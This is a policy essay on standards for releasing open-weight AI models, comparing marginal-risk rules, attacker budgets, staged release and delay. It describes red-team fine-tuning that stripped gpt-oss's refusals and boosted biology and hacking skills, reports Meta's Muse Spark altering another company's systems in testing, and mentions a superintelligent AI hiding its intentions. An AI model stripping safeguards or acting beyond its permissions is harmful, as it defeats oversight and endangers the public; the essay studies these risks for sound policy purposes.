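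The low rating for hacking applied to the models of early 2024 and depended on the assumption that AI progress would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks. Anyone can update the rating by repeating the method's steps with newer evidence. Kapoor and colleagues were also clear that the method can't settle a release decision alone. It leaves out the benefits of publishing, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act weighs against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

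The method also doesn't specify a baseline. An analyst may compare an open model with web search, with a closed model, or with a hypothetical release of the same model under tighter control. Web search improves slowly, but the best available AI model changes every few months, so the baseline changes often when a developer compares its model with other models.

### Monitoring instead of restricting

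President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered it in July 2024 and based its analysis on marginal risk. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out the need for restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it, and be ready to act if it showed greater risk.

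The government has followed the first half of this advice more fully than the second. CAISI and its British counterpart now test leading open models, sometimes before the weights are released. Zhang observes that official bodies on both sides of the Atlantic recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Monitoring models without one is in practice a decision to allow every release. The two institutes could not have held back Kimi K3, whatever their tests had found.

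Marginal risk is now a standard term, but few people apply it rigorously. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues present it as one approach to open weights and warn that it is complex in practice, because evaluators must predict how a model will change the risk after other people have adapted it. They also say that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including those from fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline, and Zhang adds that evaluators rarely share one.

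*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a more disciplined procedure. The analyst breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into separate probabilities and first estimates each one for a world in which nobody uses a language model, drawing on historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers. The analyst then estimates what AI changes. Because the baseline stays the same when a company publishes a new model, it is a useful check on comparisons between one model and the next.

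### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the idea when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also considers whether, if an attacker could not, publishing the model would still significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

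In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked their own company's model. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars of computing, who could do anything short of training a comparable model from scratch. Most published attacks on safeguards cost a tiny fraction of that amount.

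They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they tried to make it more dangerous in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to recover hidden text.

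Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking it. The table gives the results of the four main biology tests.

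| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
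| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly better than all three |

The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on three of these tests and one point above it on laboratory know-how. That one-point lead means little, because some of the margins of error are several points wide and o3 is ahead on the same test in OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss. In hacking, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of the fine-tuned model's failures came from wasting time and mishandling tools, which more training on hacking didn't fix.

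Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological help available but would not significantly advance the frontier, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. OpenAI had been able to remove the model's refusals almost completely. It argued that even without them, the model was not dangerous enough to count as High and not much better than what people could already download.

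Because gpt-oss stayed below High, a tamper-resistance requirement with its threshold at that level would have exempted it too. If a model were above the threshold but equally dangerous open models already existed, the added-risk standard would let the developer publish it, while the tamper-resistance requirement would not.

The comparison had two flaws that biased it in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to fine-tune the rival models, so they compared a maliciously trained gpt-oss with unmodified competitors, which probably overstated the risk it added. They also compared the models only on test scores, which understated that risk, although they acknowledged that models differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while DeepSeek R1 has nearly six times as many weights and Kimi K2 more than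 eight times as many, so more people could have misused gpt-oss even if all three had scored the same.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so nobody outside can confirm how far below High the model was. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether the weights should be released, or what might happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained the model heavily and published its own version.

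### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 makes marginal risk part of a wider judgment with four dimensions. The deployment environment covers where people run a model and under what rules. For open weights, that could be a hospital or an unsupervised private machine. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including a well-meaning company whose fine-tuning accidentally weakens the safeguards. Enabling capability is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

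The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when it creates more risk than society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended country and unacceptable in a poorly defended one. Because people everywhere can download open weights, a developer that looks only at its home country's defences will underestimate the harm.

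Tse and colleagues want more cautious triggers for open models than for hosted ones, because open models face more attackers in less controlled settings. They don't say how much lower the triggers should be, and they allow raising them later if the open-model community gets better at spotting threats.

Models fall into three zones for release decisions. A green-zone model gets a full release if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting sites, so the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. A model that crosses a "red line", a fixed limit for a particular danger such as biological weapons, is in the red zone, and the developer suspends its release.

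The developer compares its model with others mainly to decide how thoroughly to test it. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets a lighter check. This saves effort, but distance from the closed frontier is a poor measure of danger. If closed models improve enough, an open model that could help with a serious attack drops into the lightest category without having become any safer. The red lines should still provide protection, but only if the lighter check can detect that the model has crossed one.

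Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a careful release. Citing the model's potential for misuse, the company first asked vetted security partners to evaluate it in controlled settings, then opened hosted access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't mention any malicious fine-tuning or comparison with rival models, so the process wasn't a repeat of OpenAI's exercise. The hacking ability that Anthropic's researchers later found in GLM-5.3 makes it hard to see how the model could have belonged in the green zone.

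### How the baseline climbs

The main weakness of a pure added-risk standard is that small permitted increases can accumulate over successive releases. Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model whose worst-case score is at most five points above that of the best open model already available. If that model scores 50 at the start of the year, a developer could release one that scores 55, which would then allow the release of one that scores 60.

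| Month | Model | Worst-case score | Baseline | Added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fir | 68 | 50 | 18 | Withhold |
| March | Hazel | 55 | 50 | 5 | Release |
| June | Larch | 59 | 55 | 4 | Release |
| September | Maple | 64 | 59 | 5 | Release |
| December | Fir again | 68 | 64 | 4 | Release |

Fir is the same model in December as in January, and open models end the year 18 points higher, the same increase the regulator refused to allow all at once. If a model becomes seriously useful for making a weapon at a score of 60, Maple took open models past that point by adding only five points.

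Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and so do Wallace and colleagues, who relied on such a comparison themselves. Their baseline moved during the work. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the outside evaluator SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The other companies' releases thus made gpt-oss easier to justify, because they supported OpenAI's conclusion that releasing it would not significantly advance the state of the art.

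The rule is also harsher on the first developer to reach a new level than on those who follow. Fir's developer did nothing wrong in January; it simply built a better model early. It could have got around the rule by publishing three weaker versions first, or by waiting for less careful rivals to raise the baseline. The difference in treatment is correct as a judgment about harm, because the first release at a new level adds the most, but it creates a poor incentive because careful developers end up waiting for careless ones.

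Defenders of the marginal-risk standard can reply that the baseline does in fact rise. Once Maple is public, keeping Fir private prevents little harm and still deprives users of Fir's benefits. This is a good answer for models that have already been published, but a bad one when developers rely on releases that haven't happened yet.

Suppose three developers could each publish an equally dangerous model this month, and nobody else will catch up for a year. Open access to such a model would cause $1 billion of expected harm a month. Each developer reasons that its own release adds no risk because the other two will publish anyway. All three publish, and the expected harm over the year is $12 billion, even though the marginal risk of each release, given the other two, was zero.

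A regulator with authority over all three can avoid this by treating their releases as one decision and by including in the baseline only the models it cannot stop. For an American regulator, those would include Chinese models that are already public. Future Chinese releases are harder to classify, because they may depend partly on what American companies do.

### Who chooses the comparison

A developer that runs its own assessment picks the rival models, the tests, the tools each model may use and the gap that counts as significant. Even honest choices can affect the result. For instance, a developer might use a closed model as the baseline, although many attackers can't actually use one because its provider can monitor them and suspend their accounts.

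Statistical noise adds to the problem. If a test has a four-point margin of error, a developer whose model scores three points above the best existing one can truthfully report no clear difference. Five such releases in a row could raise the best score by 15 points without any evaluator detecting an increase.

Setting the rules in advance is part of the remedy. METR wants developers to publish their risk thresholds and not revise them for each new model, or at least to show any changes to the public or outside reviewers before testing starts. A government institute could go further by testing each leading open model once, after fine-tuning it for malicious use, and letting every developer use the results as a common baseline. This would provide the comparison that OpenAI lacked the resources to make, and a company that wants to release a model would no longer choose which rivals its model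 is compared with.

### Adding a ceiling

The simplest way to correct for the rising baseline is to add a fixed limit on absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and OpenAI considered it in its first question about gpt-oss. In the invented sequence, a ceiling of 60 would have stopped Maple in September and Fir in December, however little risk each added.

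A regulator could instead freeze the baseline for a year at a time. If it had measured every model against January's score of 50, Hazel would have passed and Larch, nine points above the baseline, would have failed. A yearly freeze limits the total rise to five points a year, but scores could still climb year after year. And if a foreign company had already published a stronger model, the regulator would be blocking models that add no risk.

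A ceiling is the better choice for dangers as serious as a man-made epidemic, but it revives the dispute over whether requiring tamper-resistant safeguards amounts to a ban. Developers can publish models below the ceiling without durable safeguards, as they could under a tamper-resistance requirement, but for models above it they must either keep the weights private or show that the safeguards will hold. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to prevent people from fine-tuning a model for harmful tasks.

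## Standards based on attacker effort, staged release and delay

A regulator can also keep a condition on releasing the most dangerous models but choose one that developers can meet. It could test safeguards against only a particular kind of attacker, have developers widen access in stages, or make them wait before publishing. Some people would impose no condition until an open model has contributed to serious harm.

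### Choosing an attacker

Every tamper-resistance requirement has an attack budget, B. A bounded version keeps the same attack condition, a(M, B) ≤ t, but the regulator sets B to match the people likely to misuse the model and accepts that a stronger attacker might succeed. The bound matters because no amount of testing can rule out every attack. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

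Zhang ranks attackers separately on six attributes, using 29 tiers in total. The table shows the three attributes that matter most for tampering. The other three are knowledge of the field, the size and structure of the group, and the equipment it can use.

| Tier | Technical skill | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Under $1,000 | Under a day |
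| 2 | Runs a model on their own machines | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week |
| 3 | Builds software around a model, such as search tools | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month |
| 4 | Changes the weights directly | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months |
| 5 | Makes technical breakthroughs | Over $10 million | Over six months |

An attacker can be in a high tier for one attribute and a low tier for another. Zhang's examples include a radicalised microbiology graduate who has several months and a shared university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and only tier 2 technical skill, and a criminal gang of five that has tier 3 skill and up to $1 million, but wants a result within a week.

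The money tiers are based partly on what past attackers spent. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A budget of $50,000 would therefore cover the typical plot but not the most ambitious ones.

Zhang leaves acceptable risk to later work, so judging which attackers a safeguard would stop requires comparing these tiers with the experiments. Refusals fail near the bottom of the table, since simple prompting tricks get past many of them and someone with tier 4 skill can usually remove the rest in under a day for less than $1,000. Defences such as TAR slow this attacker down, but not enough to push the attack into a higher tier of money or time.

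Filtering biological data does better. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attack that took tier 4 skill but only tier 1 money and time, not counting the documents it used. Collecting better documents could raise the money and time needed to tier 2 or 3. But someone with only tier 3 skill can connect the model to a library of papers without changing its weights, and filtering does little to stop the model from using them. A regulator therefore has to specify which methods the testers may use as well as how skilled they are. No published safeguard against using a model for hacking has held at tier 4.

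The standard must also specify the date at which the attacker's budget applies, because attacks get cheaper and nobody can strengthen a safeguard in copies that people already have. Suppose the computing for an attack costs $10,000 on the day of release and its price falls by three-quarters each year. After three years it would cost about $156. For it to still cost $10,000 by then, it would have to cost $640,000 on the day of release. The cost of obtaining accurate hazardous documents may fall more slowly, which is another reason to filter them out of the training data.

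### One skilled person is enough

Neither the graduate nor the gang in Zhang's examples could change a model's weights. A regulator who tested only against people like them would not fine-tune the model, so a model with good refusals might pass. But the graduate and the gang could both download a version whose safeguards someone else had already removed, so B has to reflect the most capable person willing to share such a version.

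Defenders of a bounded budget can reply that a stripped copy of a very large model is useless to someone who can't run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, or 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At Zhang's figure of roughly $40,000 per processor, the 19 would cost about $760,000, far more than the graduate has.

The reply is weaker than that figure suggests, because people can rent processors by the hour. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones. A criminal could also rent processors once and sell access to the stripped model. And the reply doesn't apply to smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one such processor.

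Under this standard, advocates of open models would have to accept that a model that fails stays private, and defenders of the requirement would have to let developers publish models that a government or a rich terrorist group could still misuse. Defenders already tolerate something similar with hosted models. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was on sale, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

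The EU's code of practice expects evaluators to match the resources of likely misusers, so its signatories have accepted a bounded budget in principle. Özcan and colleagues note that the signatories reportedly include Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models. No prominent advocate on either side appears to have endorsed a specific budget in dollars, skill and time.

### Widening access in stages

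Developers have options between hosting a model for everyone and publishing its weights to everyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. They compare the restricted downloads to UK Biobank, which shares health data with approved researchers who agree to protect it.

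Thinking Machines, which publishes open models, describes a longer sequence:

1. A limited group, including people who defend computer systems, uses the model through a monitored service.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the provider's machines, so that they can build tools with it.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model.
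5. The company publishes the weights.

The company does not treat these stages as a fixed order, and a model may never reach the last one. At each point it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary hosted access, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines says this stage captures most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial reason to think so because it runs such a service, Tinker. Customers who need to keep their data on their own machines would probably disagree.

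In a staged release in 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recalls, and published it that November after releasing smaller versions. A period of hosted access can also help by accident, as it did with Meta's Muse Spark. According to MacCarthy, Meta opened hosted access to version 1.1 on 9 July 2026 and disclosed on 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems during testing. If Meta had published the weights in July, it could not have withdrawn them after that disclosure. But Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and the hosted trial of version 1.1 is only partial evidence about how that version will behave.

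Giving the weights to vetted recipients is much riskier than letting them use the model in a sandbox. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each laboratory has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10% with 20 laboratories and 63% with 200. A leak has the same effect as a public release, except that law-abiding users may still not be permitted to use the model. For the most dangerous models, outside researchers should therefore work in a sandbox, even though they would depend on the developer's goodwill.

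Staged release would require advocates of open models to give up immediate, anonymous access for everyone, which many of them regard as the whole point of open weights. Defenders of a tamper-resistance requirement would have to let vetted people have a model whose safeguards they could remove. Among advocates of open models, Thinking Machines has come closest to accepting this compromise, but it has not yet had to withhold a model. Four outside organisations tested its model Inkling, and the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. The company found these versions comparable to existing open models and published the weights.

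The company also acknowledges that it hasn't decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it from advancing. Without written criteria, a dangerous model could stay at the hosted stage permanently, which would be the same ban on open release that critics see in a tamper-resistance requirement.

### Publishing later

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for a temporary delay. She is replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep the most dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. She thinks this can't work for long, because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip in a couple of years. Regulators would have to watch a growing number of people, with declining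 success.

She proposes using the time before a dangerous ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Governments could, for example, help power companies secure their networks or make firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, including a lag of months or years before comparable open models come out. She warns that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophe.

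In the simplest version of this rule, a developer may publish a model once the best closed models have been at its level for a fixed period. A six-month period would have delayed Amazon's Ergo by only about a week, because Ergo was already about 175 days behind by Raschka's measure of general ability when Amazon released it on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, so the same period would have delayed its release by almost four months, but an American rule would not have bound its developer. A one-year period would have delayed Ergo by about six months, during which people could have downloaded Kimi instead.

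A fixed lag is easy to check, but it has no direct connection to safety. AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. That gap may be long enough to repair many software flaws, but it is much too short to develop and stockpile new vaccines.

The alternative is to let developers publish only when defences are ready. This addresses the danger directly, but someone has to define "ready", and Thinking Machines lists how to measure readiness among its unanswered questions. Without a definition, officials could postpone release indefinitely. A regulator could combine the two versions by setting a release date and postponing it only on specific evidence, such as a failure to patch essential software.

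AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that keeping open models permanently behind closed ones would leave everyone renting the best models from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". The essay notes that companies were already imposing this lag on themselves. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. The essay opposes restrictions without confident evidence of harm, but it would accept, "if necessary", outside evaluations before release and a documented decision by the developer. This would require developers to produce evidence without setting a pass mark or a fixed delay.

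Lawfare points out that extending the buffer also slows the spread of AI's benefits. Delay has safety drawbacks too. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the Substack AI Futures Notes, objects to delaying public deployment unless companies also delay development and their own internal use, because otherwise a company can keep using a powerful model that outsiders have had no chance to examine. This objection is weaker when only the weights are delayed, because the public can still try the hosted version.

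Toner's position is a compromise, since she rejects indefinite restriction but welcomes some delay. Advocates of open models would give up matching the most capable models, and defenders of the requirement would accept that models with removable safeguards eventually become public. The open-model side has accepted delay mostly in practice, by releasing models that trail the best closed ones, rather than as a requirement.

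### Rewarding scheduled releases

A delay is easier to accept if it comes with a promise of eventual release. In an October 2026 brief for the Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a trade with the leading American AI companies. The companies want protection from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a proposed bill that would help keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate cooperation of this kind.

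Under the trade, companies would be protected from antitrust claims over their cooperation, but not from lawsuits over harm that their models cause. To claim this protection, a company would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations. Gupta and colleagues argue that many software developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them.

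Giving companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases makes publication the expected outcome, whereas a tamper-resistance requirement makes it an exception that the developer has to earn. But if evaluators insisted on safeguards that withstand every attacker, a company could keep the protection for years without publishing anything. Congress could prevent this by ending the protection when a company misses too many scheduled releases, although that would pressure evaluators to pass a dangerous model.

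There is also no obvious federal test to use. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House has no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary review, which reportedly excludes American open-weight models anyway.

Advocates of open models would gain regular releases but would help their largest competitors cooperate, including against distillation, which some open developers rely on. Defenders of the requirement would keep an independent evaluation but might have to accept one that doesn't demand durable safeguards. The closed companies would get the antitrust protection they have asked for but lose some of their exclusivity, and none appears to have agreed to the release schedule.

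Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open-weight models meet specified standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery. If the standards included tamper resistance, a developer whose model failed them would not be paid but could still publish it. This can't amount to a ban, but it also can't stop a company that would rather publish a dangerous model than collect the money.

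### Waiting for a first serious harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would not restrict open weights yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he says he is neutral about them and doubts they can last, but thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political influence. He argues that the public resists making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then demands drastic action after the first small one, so safety advocates should push for early action only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks that is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminals using open models.

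He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage, and a ban to follow, long before the internet collapses. He is more worried about bioterrorism but notes that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and prompt the government to act.

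The best objection he raises to his argument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no attack between those two points. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm people enough.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first part of that reply. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of r a year, and the interval between modest and extreme danger lasts w years, then

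> chance of no attempt during the interval = e^(−r × w), where e is about 2.72.

In an invented example with one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. If AI triples the number of attempts, the chance falls to 22%. If the interval also shrinks to six months, the chance rises to 47%. More frequent attacks therefore make waiting safe only if AI progress is slow enough.

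Alexander's argument has other weaknesses. Investigators would have to recognise that a small attack had involved an open model, and someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. A ban would also come too late for the model used in the attack, because that model would already be public. A hacking scandal might also lead to rules that cover hacking but not biology.

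His case is much stronger for hacking, where attacks are common, most are limited and defenders can learn from them. His case also has some support among people who worry about AI. Alexander, who says he is one of them, observes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights.

If the requirement were delayed, its defenders would give up the chance to prevent the first harm. Advocates of open models would lose nothing at first but would risk a hasty and much broader ban later. None of these advocates appears to have agreed to a later ban in exchange for the delay. The open letter that Microsoft (2026) published acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but rejects prohibition.

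### One model under five standards

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model called Rowan. On a 100-point scale of biological danger, the capability threshold and the pass mark are both 60. Rowan scores 72 in a worst-case evaluation. It scores 48 after an attack by one skilled person with $50,000 and a month, and 70 after an attack by a specialist team with $5 million and six months. The best open model already available scores 68, and a closed model first reached 72 two months ago.

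| Standard | Result for Rowan | Who may have the weights, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Outright requirement, using the specialist team | 70, above the pass mark of 60 | Nobody, unless the safeguards improve |
| Added risk, with an increase of up to 5 points allowed | 4 points above the best open model | Everyone, now |
| Bounded budget, using the skilled person | 48, below the pass mark of 60 | Everyone, now |
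| Tiered release | Above the threshold, so access is limited | Vetted laboratories now; the public later, or never |
| Delay of six months behind closed models | Two months behind | Everyone, in four months |

The developer could sell hosted access under all five standards. Alexander's approach would also let it publish the weights now, as long as no open model had yet caused serious harm.

If the best open model scored 50 instead of 68, Rowan would add 22 points and fail the added-risk standard. It would still pass the bounded-budget test, because that test does not depend on what else is available.

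Suppose that three months from now somebody discovers a $20,000 attack that raises Rowan's score to 65. Under the added-risk standard or the bounded budget, the weights would already be public and the developer could do nothing about them. Under tiered release, the vetted laboratories might well be the ones to find the attack, and the developer could keep the weights from everyone else. Under the delay, a month would still remain, but that would help only if the rule let the regulator reconsider and somebody had been trying to break the safeguards in the meantime.

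If a foreign company instead published an equally dangerous model next week, keeping Rowan private would prevent very little harm. The added-risk standard would automatically account for this. The outright requirement would still keep Rowan private indefinitely, and the delay would make its users wait four months for a model no more dangerous than one they could already download.
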